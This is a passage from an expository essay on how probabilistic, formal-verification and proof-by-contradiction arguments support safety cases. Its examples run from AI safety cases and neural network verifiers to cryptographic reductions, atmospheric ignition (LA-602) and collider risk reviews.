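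*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* applies both methods to part of a safety case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. The claim is that the developer can detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline within seven days. Its subclaims are that monitoring detects the attack within one day, that staff update the safety case within five days, and that the system goes offline within one more day. Including the side claims, the assessor must supply seven probabilities. For illustration, the paper uses values between 60% and 90%. Their product is about 17%. The doubts add up to 150%, so the sum-of-doubts method gives a confidence of zero.

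To reach 95% confidence in the seven-day claim, each of the seven values would have to be about 99.3% by either method. According to the paper, this is likely to be extremely difficult, since some of the values are judgements about uncertain future events, and the claim is only a fragment of a much larger case. The paper also proposes using language models in place of experts in a Delphi exercise, where participants give estimates, see one another's reasons and revise. This is meant to make the values easier to reproduce, though they could still be wrong.

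The paper lists independence among the assumptions of both methods, but in the derivations by Bloomfield and Rushby only the product method requires independence. The three subclaims are probably not independent, because the same team and budget may support all of them. If their failures tend to coincide, all three subclaims are more likely to be true together, so the real confidence is higher than the product. Shared causes of failure are therefore less harmful here than with the two relief valves, where the argument fails only if both valves fail.

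Both methods also give more thorough cases lower scores, because each additional claim brings some doubt. Wallmann and Kleiter's *Degradation in Probability Logic* analyses a related effect, in which extra premises widen the range of possible probabilities for the conclusion. Bloomfield and Rushby answer that extra steps may be better justified than the single large step they replace. For the most critical aircraft software, the DO-178C standard requires an intermediate level of requirements between the high-level requirements and the code. This adds evidence that could be doubted, but engineers can verify two short steps more convincingly than one long one. Assessors may therefore adjust the calculated figure, though *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* objects that such adjustments are subjective.

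Bloomfield and Rushby advise caution with the absolute numbers, because the inputs vary with the assessor and the generic methods probably underestimate confidence in systems that have proved reliable, such as aircraft. They recommend using the results to find weak parts of an argument and to compare versions of it. If an assessor is 90% sure of one premise and 99% sure of four others, the first premise contributes most of the total doubt, so more evidence would help most there. It would be much harder to defend a claim that the total doubt was below 1 in 10,000.

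Some assessors instead count objections, known as defeaters. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes "Baconian probabilities", which record how many of the known defeaters have been resolved. A score of 9 out of 10 does not mean a probability of 90%, because the remaining defeater may be trivial or fatal. The method also does not define how much confidence increases when another defeater is resolved.

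### When "cannot" becomes "probably would not"

In the calculations above, the uncertainty concerned whole premises, such as "the vessel cannot burst below 40 bar". Many safety arguments instead have a "probably" inside the conditional, as in "if the system were dangerous, it would probably fail this test". The system passes, and the author concludes that it is probably not dangerous. This inference is invalid, although it resembles contraposition. Suppose that 95% of dangerous systems fail the test and that every system a factory makes is dangerous. The premise is then true, but every system from the factory that passes is dangerous.

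Adams (1965), in *The Logic of Conditionals*, had already found that using ordinary propositional logic to judge inferences with conditionals leads to fallacies. The psychologist Jacob Cohen (1994), in *The Earth Is Round (p < .05)*, illustrated the problem with two arguments. In the first, if a person is a Martian, that person is not a member of Congress. This person is a member of Congress, and is therefore not a Martian. That argument is valid, but the same form of argument can fail when its first premise is only probable. If a person is an American, that person is probably not a member of Congress, since very few Americans are. It does not follow that a member of Congress is probably not an American. Only Americans can be members, so membership proves that the person is an American.

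Cohen was criticizing the significance test, in which a researcher assumes that there is no effect (the null hypothesis) and calculates how often data at least as extreme as those observed would then occur. If such data would occur less than 5% of the time, many researchers conclude that the null hypothesis is probably false. Falk and Greenbaum (1995), in *Significance Tests Die Hard*, call this the "illusion of probabilistic proof by contradiction". They attribute its persistence partly to its resemblance to the valid form, and also to ambiguous language and social pressure. Cohen cites a study by Michael Oakes in which 68 of 70 academic psychologists made this mistake.

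A medical example from Cohen shows how large the error can be. About 2% of adults have schizophrenia, and a hypothetical screening test correctly identifies 95% of those who have it and 97% of those who do not. Among 1,000 adults, about 50 would test positive, and about 30 of those would be healthy. A positive result still looks like strong evidence of illness, because a healthy person would test positive only 3% of the time.

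Mulaik, Raju and Harshman (1997) defend significance tests in *There Is a Time and a Place for Significance Testing*, where they treat a test result as provisional evidence that further evidence can overturn. Someone writing a safety case could defend a passed test in the same way. A pass counts against danger if a safe system is more likely to pass than a dangerous one. How much it counts depends on how likely danger was before the test.

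### What a passed test shows

Suppose there is a 10% chance before the test that a system is dangerous. A dangerous system has a 20% chance of passing, and a safe system always passes. Among 1,000 such systems, 100 are dangerous and 20 of those pass, along with all 900 safe ones. Of the 920 systems that pass, 20 are dangerous, or about 2.2%.

If the chance of danger before the test is 50%, then 500 of 1,000 systems are dangerous, and 100 of those pass, along with all 500 safe ones. A system that passes therefore has a 100 in 600 chance of being dangerous, or about 17%. A developer who puts the initial chance of danger at 10% and a critic who puts it at 50% can agree on everything about the test and still disagree about whether to release the system.

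Bayes' theorem gives the general formula. With D for "the system is dangerous", and safe systems that always pass,

P(D | pass) = P(D) × P(pass | D) / [P(D) × P(pass | D) + P(¬D)].

If dangerous systems cannot pass, P(pass | D) is zero, and so is the probability that a system that passes is dangerous, whatever the starting probability, as long as it is below 100%. This is the case in which contraposition works. Once dangerous systems have any chance of passing, the starting probability matters. Lowering the probability of danger from 10% to 1 in 10,000 with a single test requires that a dangerous system have no more than about a 1 in 1,100 chance of passing. Starting from 50%, that chance must be no more than about 1 in 10,000.

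The starting probability is often a matter of judgement, but the conclusion of a safety case depends on it even if the case doesn't state it. The author can at least state how likely a dangerous system would be to pass, so that readers can use their own starting probabilities. The author should also explain the basis for that likelihood. Testers need systems known to be dangerous to estimate it directly, and for a new kind of harm there may be none.

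### Tests with a shared blind spot

If one test is too weak, running more independent tests quickly lowers the chance that a dangerous system passes them all. A dangerous system with a 20% chance of passing each test has a 4% chance of passing two and a 0.032% chance of passing five.

Often, however, a system passes because the tests cannot detect what is wrong with it, and then it will pass the next test of the same type too. Suppose that 15 of the 100 dangerous systems have a fault that none of the tests can reveal, while each of the other 85 has a 1 in 17 chance of passing any given test. On average 20 still pass the first test, so a single test looks exactly as good as before. The chances that a system is dangerous after it has passed every test are then:

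| Tests passed | Independent tests | Tests with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| 2 | 0.44% | 1.7% |
| 5 | 0.004% | 1.6% |

With the blind spot, further tests can never bring the chance below about 1.6%, because those 15 systems always pass. Similarly, an inspector who measures the vessel's wall at the same twenty points every month will never find rust elsewhere. Proxy tasks, which stand in for the harmful activity when testing an AI system, have the same limitation if they all depend on the same way of drawing out the system's abilities. A different kind of test, even a weaker one, may be more useful than many repetitions of the same kind.

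### Errors in the argument itself

The sum of doubts covers only the premises that the author has listed, and only if the derivation is correct. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, deal with the possibility that the argument has a flaw its authors have not noticed. Let X be a catastrophe and A the statement that the argument about it is sound. A report that gives a probability for X really gives P(X | A), the probability if its argument is sound. The probability that matters is

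P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | ¬A) P(¬A).

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of the catastrophe if it is. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the reader's estimate of the risk, a thousand times the report's figure. Making the report's calculation more precise would hardly change the reader's estimate.

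In a proof by contradiction, P(X | A) is zero because a sound argument excludes the harm, so only the second term remains. This is the same product as in the vessel example, except that ¬A now includes forgotten premises and mistakes in the derivation as well as false premises. An author who adds up doubts about the premises should therefore also add the probability that the argument itself is flawed. If five premises each have a 1 in 50,000 chance of being false and the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an unnoticed flaw, the bound is 11 in 10,000, eleven times the target of 1 in 10,000.

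Ord and colleagues consider a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake in each simple calculation reasonable, based on several rough estimates. Journals in a large biomedical database retracted about 6 papers in 100,000, but a statistical model suggested a rate between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They note that retractions are likely to understate the problem because many flawed papers are never retracted. In hospitals, where mistakes can kill, about 1–2% of drug administrations involve a dose error. None of these figures comes from safety cases, and Ord and colleagues acknowledge that error rates may differ between fields.

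They divide the possible errors into three kinds, because an argument can fail through its theory, its model or its calculations:

- **Theory.** Lord Kelvin estimated the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years from the rate at which it loses heat. Physicists did not yet know about radioactivity, which supplies additional heat.
- **Model.** The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the underlying physics, but their model left out the contribution of one isotope, lithium-7.
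- **Calculation.** NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

Longer arguments have more steps that could be wrong. Ord and colleagues examined an analysis of collider risk that took about 30 steps to reach a bound of two in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the bound.

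### Objections to the argument from error

When a report gives a probability of one in a billion, allowing for error nearly always raises the estimate, because the true probability can be only slightly lower but could be much higher. Ord and colleagues accept the objection that an unnoticed error might just as well have made the estimate too high as too low, but only for ordinary risks.

Any argument may contain a flaw, but Ord and colleagues say it can still be good enough if the chance of a flaw is small enough for the stakes. They add that an independent second argument can reduce that chance. They also don't reject very low probabilities in general, and cite Eliezer Yudkowsky's observation that nobody could run a lottery without correctly predicting probabilities below one in a million.

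Another worry is that the reasoning would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil, because nobody can prove that doing so won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that, with no plausible mechanism for disaster, holding the pencil seems just as likely to cause one as dropping it, so the two risks cancel out. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses a related objection, Pascal's mugging, in which someone uses a tiny probability of an enormous disaster to justify almost any prohibition. It dismisses the objection as irrelevant to AI because the claimed probabilities of disaster there are far from tiny.

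The reasoning also applies to *Probing the Improbable* itself. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the paper is wrong and that readers should take a report's figure of one in a billion at face value. If there is a 10% chance that the correct figure is instead one in a million, the overall estimate still rises to about one in 10 million. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) extends the point to the courts. It quotes a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 10^−40 and warns that such a number means little when the chance of an error in the estimate is far greater.

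The hardest quantity to estimate is P(X | ¬A), because an unsound argument can still have a true conclusion. If the argument fails, readers are left with the probability they would have given the harm without it. This is negligible for the pencil but much higher for a vessel whose twin burst last year. Ord and colleagues calculated a limit on this probability for the Large Hadron Collider, assuming that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths with 6.5 billion people at risk. Even if the chance of a flawed argument were only 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it overconfident to assume so low a figure without a substantial argument for it.

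## Proofs by contradiction carried out by software

The engineers in the pressure-vessel example found the contradiction themselves. Engineers who can describe a system in logical formulas can instead search for a contradiction with a solver, a program that looks for values of the variables that make every formula in a list true. They enter the formulas that describe the system, add the claim that the unacceptable impact occurs (the negation of the safety property), and run the solver.

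If the solver reports "unsatisfiable", no values make all the formulas true, so the harm is impossible in any system that fits the description. If it reports "satisfiable", it also returns values that describe a situation in which the harm occurs. Engineers can use this situation, known as a counterexample, to find the fault. A solver can also run out of time without giving either answer, which is not evidence of safety.

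The simplest solvers handle only variables that are true or false. SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers also handle numbers and other kinds of data, so engineers can use them on real programs.

### Two traffic lights

Two traffic lights, A and B, control two roads that cross, and they must never both be green. Time passes in steps, and both lights start red. In the first draft of the design, a light may turn green only if the other light is red. An engineer gives the solver the starting state, this rule and the claim that both lights are green after one step. The solver returns "satisfiable" because both lights start red, so the rule allows both to turn green in the same step.

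To fix this, the engineer adds a token that only one light can hold at a time:

- Start: both lights are red, and A holds the token.
- Rule 1: a red light can turn green only if it holds the token when the step begins.
- Rule 2: the token can pass to the other light only in a step that begins and ends with both lights red.

With induction, the solver can cover every step of the new design in two queries, whereas checking the first hundred steps would not rule out a violation at the next one. In the first query, the solver looks for a starting state that violates the safety property. In the second, it looks for a single step from a state that satisfies the property to one that violates it. If both queries are unsatisfiable, the lights are never both green, because the first violation would have to be either at the start or one step after a safe state.

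The first query is unsatisfiable because both lights start red. The second is satisfied when A is green, B is red and holds the token, and B then turns green. The query includes this starting state because it allows any state in which at most one light is green, even one the lights can never reach. The design is not at fault, because A is never green while B holds the token.

The engineer therefore proves the stronger property that any green light holds the token. Only one light can hold the token, so the lights are never both green. The starting state satisfies the stronger property because neither light is green. For the inductive step, suppose the property is true before a step and false after it. Then one of the lights, say A, is green after the step while B holds the token. The step ended with a green light, so by rule 2 the token did not move, and B also held it before the step. If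 A was already green, the property was false before the step, which contradicts the supposition. If A was red, it turned green without the token, which contradicts rule 1. The same argument works with A and B exchanged, so the solver reports "unsatisfiable".

Two lights and a token have only eight possible combinations, which a person could check by hand. Real systems have far too many states for that. Finding a property strong enough for the inductive step is often the hardest part of the work.

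### Properties that hold for an empty reason

Suppose the engineer mistypes rule 1 so that no light can turn green. The solver still proves that the lights are never both green. A check for contradictory premises finds nothing wrong, because two permanently red lights satisfy all the formulas.

Vacuity detection is an automated check for this kind of mistake. Purandare and Somenzi, in *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, describe it as a search for properties that hold and would still hold if they were stricter. In the example, the engineer can replace "B is green" with "true" in the property, so that "A and B are never both green" becomes "A is never green". If the solver proves this too, the engineer knows that the first proof did not depend on coordination between the lights. Software can make such replacements throughout a long specification and repeat the proof after each one.

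A textbook case is the requirement that a grant eventually follows every request, which is true of any system that never receives a request. Purandare and Somenzi say that such a result often indicates a problem in the model, its environment or the property. It is not always an error, though, since a company may have switched off the feature that sends requests.

Sometimes the property holds whatever the system does, so proving it shows nothing about the system. *Breaking Provably Secure Systems* (2010), a post on computer scientist Richard Lipton's blog, describes a man who wanted to prove that his operating system leaked no information. Lipton showed him that his formula for security was a theorem of set theory, true of every function. The man replied that they would have to find another formula to prove.

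### Unsafe outputs of a neural network

A trained neural network is also a formula, though a long one. Each artificial neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, and in many networks it then applies the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Engineers can choose a region of inputs, define which outputs are unsafe, and use a solver to check whether any input in the region produces an unsafe output. A result of "unsatisfiable" means that no input in the region does, which testing could not establish.

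These proofs are difficult because each ReLU has two cases, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2^300 combinations of cases, or about 10^90. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced an SMT solver that handles ReLUs directly and splits them into their two cases only when necessary. The paper reports tests on a prototype of ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, whose networks were about ten times larger than earlier methods could analyse.

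The ACAS Xu prototype has 45 networks, each with 300 neurons. Five inputs describe the state of the aircraft, and the smallest of five outputs determines which turn the system advises. The ACAS Xu test set now has 186 questions about whether these networks satisfy given properties. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition each tool had 116 seconds per question, and three tools answered all 186. They proved the property in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47.

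The leading tools now combine bounds with splitting. For example, a very small network might take one input *x* between −1 and 1, compute ReLU(*x*) and ReLU(−*x*) in two neurons, and output their sum. Suppose outputs above 1.5 are unsafe. Each neuron's value lies between 0 and 1, so the output is at most 2, which does not rule out an unsafe output. The tool then splits the input range at zero. If *x* is between 0 and 1, the second neuron is zero and the output is at most 1. If *x* is between −1 and 0, the first neuron is zero and the output is again at most 1. The tool has therefore proved that the network's output is never unsafe for inputs in this range. Real tools calculate tighter bounds and may split thousands of times, running many of the pieces in parallel on graphics processors.

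The field is growing. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, counted 8 teams and 25 sets of questions, and a year later there were 11 teams and 30 sets. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, answered 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Results on individual sets varied widely:

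| Test set | What the networks do | Inputs that can vary | Questions | Answered by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Advise aircraft on turns | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| cersyve | Certify the safety of controllers | 2–6 | 12 | 100% |
| cGAN | Generate images of a vehicle ahead | 5 | 21 | 95% |
| CIFAR-100 | Classify photographs | 3,072 | 200 | 80% |
| Challenging Certified Training | Classify photographs | Thousands | 60 | 63% |

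The percentages do not measure how often the tools would succeed on a typical network. The CIFAR-100 set excludes easy questions, and the last set includes questions chosen because α,β-CROWN had failed to answer them in 1,000 seconds. Difficulty also depends on more than network size, since some of the cGAN networks have tens of millions of parameters but only five inputs that can vary.

A safety case also needs a proof of the right property. The inputs to ACAS Xu are physical quantities, so engineers can write down the dangerous situations. Nobody has a formula for "this photograph contains a pedestrian", so proofs about image classifiers usually concern robustness, which means that no small change to the pixels of a particular photograph changes the network's answer. A proof of robustness covers only that photograph, and the original answer may have been wrong. Even this limited property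 is hard to guarantee. The last set in the table uses networks trained to make such proofs easier. One of them classifies 57% of its test photographs correctly, but only 35% are both classified correctly and proved robust to changes of up to 8/255 in each pixel's brightness.

The cersyve set is the most similar to the traffic lights example. Its networks include a model of the machine that the controller operates. One of its two properties is that if the machine is in a given set of safe states, it will still be in that set at the next step, which is the inductive step again. Three tools answered all 12 questions. The largest network in the competition, an image classifier, has 138 million parameters. General-purpose AI models are far larger, and safety arguments about them rely on other kinds of evidence.

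### Checking the solver's answer

A "satisfiable" answer is easier for others to check than an "unsatisfiable" one, because only the former comes with a counterexample on which anyone can run the network. When two tools disagree, the competition's rules therefore place the burden of proof on the tool that reports a violation, which must supply a valid counterexample.

A tool loses 150 points for a wrong answer and earns 10 for a correct one. Even so, the organisers recorded at least one incorrect answer or missing counterexample for 8 of the 13 tools. Most of these cases came from a single new tool with a late bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples. The organisers can catch a false proof only if they know the right answer or another tool finds a counterexample, so some test sets contain hidden counterexamples or questions with known answers.

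A tool can also give a correct answer without proving it. SobolBox samples a network's outputs, searches for extreme values, and reports "unsatisfiable" if the range it has found contains no unsafe output. Its developer describes these results as high-confidence but unsound, since the true range may be wider. SobolBox gave this answer 115 times on ACAS Xu without a penalty, but received two penalties in 21 questions on the cGAN set. Its good record on one kind of network was a poor guide to its performance on another, as can happen with ordinary testing.

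Two researchers at Stony Brook University built vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. The organisers recorded no incorrect answers for it. Its users would not have to trust its code if it also produced a proof that a small independent program could check. Ladner and colleagues list such proofs for every "unsatisfiable" answer as a long-term goal of the competition.

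### Rounding errors

Most of these tools analyze neural networks as if computers did exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. A computer that keeps four significant digits and adds 0.4 to 1,000 gets 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8 and then 1,001. The result depends on the order of the additions, which varies between the programs that run neural networks.

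Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, turned this into an attack on MIPVerify, a tool that either proves robustness or gives a counterexample. They began with a photograph for which MIPVerify had proved the network robust. They dimmed it to the point where dimming it by another ten-millionth would make the proof fail. Next they used MIPVerify to find the permitted alteration that brought the network closest to a different answer. Finally they made tiny random changes to the pixels until the running network gave the wrong answer.

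Jia and Rinard tried this on 64 images with five standard ways of computing the same network, 320 cases in all. In 82 of them they found an altered image that the proof had ruled out. They succeeded in 32 of 64 cases with the fastest but least precise method, and in 8 of 64 with another. They had deliberately moved each image to the edge of what MIPVerify could prove, so these figures are not error rates for ordinary photographs. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) found such failures for unaltered test images as well.

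Jia and Rinard reject the obvious remedy of proving slightly more than necessary, such as proving robustness to changes of up to 0.1 but claiming it only up to 0.09999, because nobody has shown that the margin is large enough. They prefer tools that round every bound in the safe direction. Such a tool must account for how the network will run, and a later change of hardware or software could invalidate its proof. Another solution is to restrict the network's numbers to multiples of a fixed step larger than any possible rounding error, so that rounding to the nearest step removes the errors.

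The competition's organisers had a related problem because they used to accept counterexamples that satisfied the conditions only approximately. One tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026 the organisers have run every proposed counterexample on one fixed version of the software. If the software's output misses the conditions by no more than 0.0001, the tool that proposed the counterexample still receives its points, but the counterexample cannot overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this software rounds too, so the results in borderline cases depend on the software they chose.

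In a safety case, "the network computes this formula" is a premise, like the pump's pressure limit. Whoever writes the safety case should name the software and hardware for which that premise is true.

### Security proofs in cryptography

Cryptographers use the same form of argument, usually without a solver. To prove that a scheme is secure, they assume an attacker can break it, then show how to use that attacker to solve a mathematical problem they believe nobody can solve in a reasonable time. They call this argument a reduction. The unacceptable impact is a successful attack, and its consequence is a fast solution to the hard problem.

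Michael Rabin's 1979 encryption scheme is a short example. The owner of the key multiplies two large secret primes and publishes the product *n*. To encrypt a number, a sender squares it and keeps the remainder after division by *n*. Breaking the scheme means finding a square root of that remainder. The hard problem is finding the two primes from *n*.

With the tiny value *n* = 77, the reduction starts by choosing a number at random, say 10. Its square, 100, leaves a remainder of 23 when divided by 77. The reduction gives 23 to the attacker, who returns one of the four numbers whose squares leave that remainder: 10, 32, 45 or 67. Suppose the attacker returns 32. The difference between 32 and 10 is 22, and the largest number that divides both 22 and 77 is 11, one of the secret primes. The answer 45 would reveal the other prime, 7. The answers 10 and 67 would reveal nothing, but the attacker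 cannot tell which of the four numbers was the original choice, so each attempt succeeds half the time. After 20 attempts, the chance of still not having the primes is about one in a million.

An attacker who could break the scheme for a large *n* could therefore be used to factor *n*. Nobody has published a fast way to factor large numbers on an ordinary computer, so cryptographers conclude that no such attacker exists. They have proved the reduction but not that factoring is hard, which they accept because mathematicians have looked for a fast method for decades without finding one. A large quantum computer would make factoring easy, since a fast method for such machines already exists.

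The example also shows how a correct proof can mislead. Suppose an outsider persuades the key's owner to decrypt a number the outsider has chosen. The outsider squares 10, sends 23, receives 32 and finds the primes. The owner has done what the attacker does in the reduction, so the outsider can use the proof's method to break the system. The theorem is still true, but it covers only attackers who do no more than intercept messages.

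The number of times a reduction runs the attacker also matters. Suppose the best way to solve the hard problem takes 2^100 steps and the reduction has to run the attacker 2^40 times. The proof then shows only that an attack takes at least about 2^60 steps, which a wealthy opponent may be able to carry out.

### The dispute over provable security

Koblitz and Menezes (2004), in *Another Look at "Provable Security"*, examined several typical results of this kind. They found some of the formal proofs consistent with common sense and gave informal reasons to reject what others appeared to establish. They concluded that the theorem-and-proof style of pure mathematics has limited relevance to the security of real systems and often produces confusing and misleading papers. Their later survey, *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, collects further examples over fifteen years. Some concern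 poor descriptions of the protocol, including Bluetooth's. Others concern inadequate definitions of security, including some that ignore side channels such as the time or power a device uses while working with a secret key.

The cryptographer Oded Goldreich replied in *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006) that the claims about the limited relevance of proofs were "utterly wrong", and attributed them to philosophical flaws and misconceptions about theoretical cryptography. He opened the essay with an engineer's remark that a lasting building needs foundations, even though a cabin can do without them. Another theorist, Lipton, disagreed with Goldreich and wrote in *Breaking Provably Secure Systems* that Koblitz had made some serious points.

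Both sides can accept every line of the Rabin reduction, but they disagree about how much it is worth when the definition of an attack may be incomplete. A reduction is still useful because it gives critics a stated definition to examine. An author who cites a security proof in a safety case should say what the proof assumes an attacker can do, which problem it assumes is hard, and how much strength the reduction loses. The author also needs separate evidence that real attackers have no other options.

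### Bugs in formally verified systems

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues looked for such gaps in working software. A distributed system is a group of computers that provide one service together, often by keeping copies of the same data. The study covered three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, whose developers had proved that the software met its specification. IronFleet's proofs rely on an SMT solver. For Verdi and Chapar, people wrote the proofs and a program checked each step.

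Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs:

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified program to the network, disk and operating system | 11 | A server erased its old backup before it had safely written the new one |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build program missed the message that the prover had crashed |
| Specification | 2 | A test asserted something that was always true |

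Fonseca and colleagues searched three verified prototypes for more than eight months and found no bugs in the protocols that keep the copies consistent. These protocols are notoriously hard to implement. In one year of bug reports for four widely used systems without such proofs, they counted 12 protocol bugs. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are much larger and have many more users, and three prototypes are a small sample. The absence of protocol bugs is still good evidence that the proofs worked where they applied. A verified part can fail only if its developers make a mistake in the program and another in the specification or tools that hides it.

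The connecting code had no such protection. Chapar's proofs assumed that the network delivered every message exactly once, but its servers communicated by a method that can lose or repeat messages. A repeated message could overwrite new data with old. The proofs were correct, but this premise was false, as in the example of the closed vessel, where sunlight heated the water. Nine of the 11 bugs in this code could make a server crash or hang.

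The mistakes in the specifications and tools were harder to notice, because the programs appeared to work. The always-true test in Chapar could never detect the inconsistency it was meant to find, so it was as vacuous as Lipton's formula. IronFleet's specification did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch off the protection against repeated requests, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers did not regard this as a bug, because they understood the required property differently, but they added a comment to the code explaining the limit.

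Two of the tool bugs together could have given a developer a "verified" program that had never been proved correct, even if it contained the statement "assert false". IronFleet came with incompatible libraries that crashed its prover, and the build program then reported success.

Simple tests can reveal many of these problems. Developers can give the tools a program they know is wrong and check that verification fails. They can also put a bug into a correct program and see whether the proof still succeeds. If it does, the specification does not cover the behaviour that the bug changed. Fonseca and colleagues built a set of such tests and a program that repeats, reorders and drops network messages. Together they detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

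## Atmospheric ignition and particle colliders

In 1942 the physicists planning the first atomic bomb asked whether it might ignite the atmosphere. Wiescher and Langanke (2024) report in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* that Edward Teller raised the possibility at a meeting in Berkeley, California. Air is mostly nitrogen, and nitrogen nuclei release energy when they fuse. If the bomb fused enough nuclei, the heat might fuse the nitrogen around them, and the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere.

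Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at the Los Alamos laboratory, estimated that a chain reaction was very unlikely, but nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. The first test, Trinity, went ahead in July 1945. A year later Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a classified report, LA-602, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*. The report came too late to inform the decision about Trinity, but the laboratory was already considering much larger bombs.

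### Energy gained and energy lost

The argument by Konopinski and colleagues has the form of a proof by contradiction, though they did not call it one. If the reaction spread without limit, each region of air it reached would have to gain at least as much energy from fusion as it lost, or the region would cool and the reaction would die out. They calculated that the losses exceed the gains at every temperature, so the reaction does not spread. They ruled out the harm by refuting one of its necessary conditions, as in the pressure vessel example.

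Most of the loss is radiation. Electrons in very hot air give off X-rays when they pass close to nuclei, and the X-rays escape because the surrounding air is transparent to them. The gain was harder to calculate, and here Konopinski and colleagues deliberately exaggerated the danger:

- **Chance of fusion.** In one version of the calculation, they assumed that two nitrogen nuclei react whenever they touch, even at low energies, where electrical repulsion would normally keep them apart.
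- **Energy released.** They credited every reaction with 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), the yield of one of the most energetic reactions.
- **Energy kept.** They assumed that the fragments leave all their energy where the reaction happens and carry none of it away.

The report defines the safety factor as the ratio of losses to gains. A value above 1 means the reaction dies out. The factor falls as the temperature rises. The abstract puts its minimum at about 1.6, just beyond 10 MeV, and a passage in the text mentions a margin of about 2.5. At such temperatures, an error of a factor of two or three in the calculated rates could have reversed the result.

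The argument therefore also depended on the premise that no bomb would make the air that hot. A temperature of 10 MeV is more than 100 billion degrees, but Wiescher and Langanke say that nuclear explosions heat the air to a few million degrees. Konopinski and colleagues calculated that a bomb would have to heat a sphere of air about 57 metres in radius to start a lasting reaction. Heating it to 10 MeV would take the complete fission of about 1,500 tonnes of material, even if all the energy went into the air. The Trinity bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium. A larger fireball would also lose energy to X-rays, which would collide with hot electrons as they crossed it and carry off some of the electrons' energy.

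Konopinski and colleagues concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the nitrogen reaction to spread, and that unlimited spread was even less likely. They left open a "distant" chance that the air might burn in some less simple way than they had assumed. Because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, they recommended further work. They also noted that a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres might still cause a worldwide catastrophe through shock and radioactive contamination. This last point concerns how the unacceptable impact is defined, because a proof that the whole atmosphere will not burn does not rule out a smaller disaster.

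Experimental support came in the 1950s from an accelerator that Oak Ridge National Laboratory built to measure how readily nitrogen, oxygen and similar nuclei fuse. The measurements showed that fusion was less likely than Konopinski and colleagues had assumed. According to Wiescher and Langanke, secrecy rules prevented anyone from telling the experimenters directly why the data were wanted. The experimenters therefore had little reason to hope for a particular result, which makes their support unusually independent.

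Even so, the report left out a reaction in which neutrons from a nuclear explosion turn nitrogen into radioactive carbon-14. By the 1960s, bomb tests had doubled the proportion of carbon-14 in the atmosphere. The omission shows that three experts who deliberately made pessimistic assumptions could still overlook a reaction that nitrogen undergoes near a bomb, although this one did not make ignition any more likely.

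### The Castle Bravo test

An overlooked reaction did matter in the Castle Bravo test at Bikini Atoll in March 1954, when the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 its designers expected. The designers knew that the lithium-6 in the fuel would absorb neutrons and produce tritium, which fuses and releases a great deal of energy. They treated lithium-7, which made up more than half of the lithium, as practically inert. But very fast neutrons in the explosion split lithium-7 too, producing more tritium. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

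A safety argument for the test would have relied on the premise that the yield could not greatly exceed 8 megatons, which in turn depended on the premise that lithium-7 contributes almost nothing. The calculation was otherwise sound. The designers of Castle Bravo had not measured the lithium-7 reaction and in effect set its contribution to zero. In LA-602, Konopinski and colleagues also faced an unmeasured reaction, but they assumed that nitrogen reacts as readily as its size allows. An author who wants an upper limit on a harm should follow LA-602, because a best estimate can underestimate the harm even if it is more accurate on average.

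### Cosmic rays as earlier experiments

For particle colliders, physicists looked for places where similar collisions had already happened rather than calculating what a collision would do.

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory, accelerates gold nuclei to nearly the speed of light and collides them. Before it opened in 2000, newspapers reported fears that it could destroy the Earth, and the laboratory's director commissioned a review. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues considered three possibilities: a black hole that swallows matter, a lump of "strange matter" that converts ordinary matter into more of itself, and a change in the vacuum. The last is possible if empty space is not in its lowest-energy state. A violent collision might then tip a tiny region into a lower state, and the region would grow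 at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

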